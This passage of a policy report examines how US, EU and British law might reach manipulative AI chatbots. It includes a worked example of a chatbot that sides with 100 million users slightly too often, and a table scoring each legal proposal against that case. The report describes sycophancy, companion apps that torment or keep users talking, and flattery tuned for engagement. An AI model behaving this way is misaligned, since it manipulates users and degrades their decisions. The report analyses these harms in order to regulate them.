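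*TransUnion v. Ramirez* requires plaintiffs in federal court to show a concrete injury, so state courts would have to hear most cases brought under a federal right of this kind. Congress could still widen the list of harms. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products. Its definition of harm includes emotional distress and any distortion of a person's behaviour that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. That might cover a companion app that torments a lonely user, but probably not a chatbot that politely makes a good argument about taxes. A looser definition would cover more manipulation but would be more likely to be struck down under the First Amendment.

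### Plans in Europe and Britain

The European Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act at the end of 2026. It consulted in 2025 on deceptive interfaces, addictive design and personalisation that exploits people's weaknesses. The European Parliament and national governments would have to agree on any proposal, which usually takes more than a year. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, supports a new law. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, argues that regulators should enforce existing laws first.

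The law could settle whether addictive design is unfair, and it might shift some of the burden of proof to companies. It would be most useful against apps that discourage users from saying goodbye, and against flattery that a company has tuned to keep people talking. Because it is consumer law, it would probably not cover influence on how people vote. If "addictive" were defined too broadly, the law could restrict products for little more than being popular.

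Britain has no general AI law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for companies that build the most powerful models, but no bill has followed. The government has preferred to extend existing laws. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for unfair commercial practices without going to court first. In February 2026 ministers promised to apply the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That would close the gap Ofcom encountered with the standalone Grok app, but only for output that is already illegal.

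### Mild sycophancy under each proposal

Suppose a chatbot used by 100 million adults takes their side slightly too often. The harm to each user, mostly from longer quarrels and poor decisions, is equivalent to losing five dollars, for a total of $500 million. Nobody dies, and the company has never advertised the chatbot's advice as honest.

| Proposal | Would it reach the flattery? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
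| Florida's criminal liability | No | Agreeing with a user is not participating in a crime |
| Duty of care | Possibly | Only if a regulator can enforce it and quarrels count as a loss |
| CLAIM Act | Very unlikely | It concerns harm that agents do to third parties |
| FRONTIER Act | No | The harm is not catastrophic as the July version defined it |
| MONITOR Act | Unlikely | Officials would have to refuse approval over flattery |
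| SAFE AI Act | Unlikely | Officials would have to write a standard for flattery |
| Penalties scaled to people affected | Not alone | The company must first have broken some other law |
| Compulsory incident data | Only with random sampling | No single chat looks like an incident |
| Right to sue over manipulation | Probably not | Mild flattery is not highly offensive and may not steer anyone |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Possibly | If flattery that prolongs use counts as addictive design |
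| British plans | Very unlikely | The flattery is legal content, and no purchase depends on it |

Even the child-safety bills would not cover this case, because the users are adults. The SAFE KIDS Act, which Schiff introduced with the Utah Republican John Curtis in June, would require safer design and parental settings (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026).

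In theory, a duty of care would make enforcement follow severity most closely. If retraining the model would cost $20 million and remove half the harm, it would prevent $250 million in harm, and Hand's test would clearly require it. But that estimate relies on an invented figure of five dollars in harm per user. At ten cents per user, the same retraining would prevent only $5 million in harm, and the company could reasonably leave the model alone. Random sampling would not settle the per-user figure, because it can show how often a chatbot flatters people but not how much the flattery harms them.
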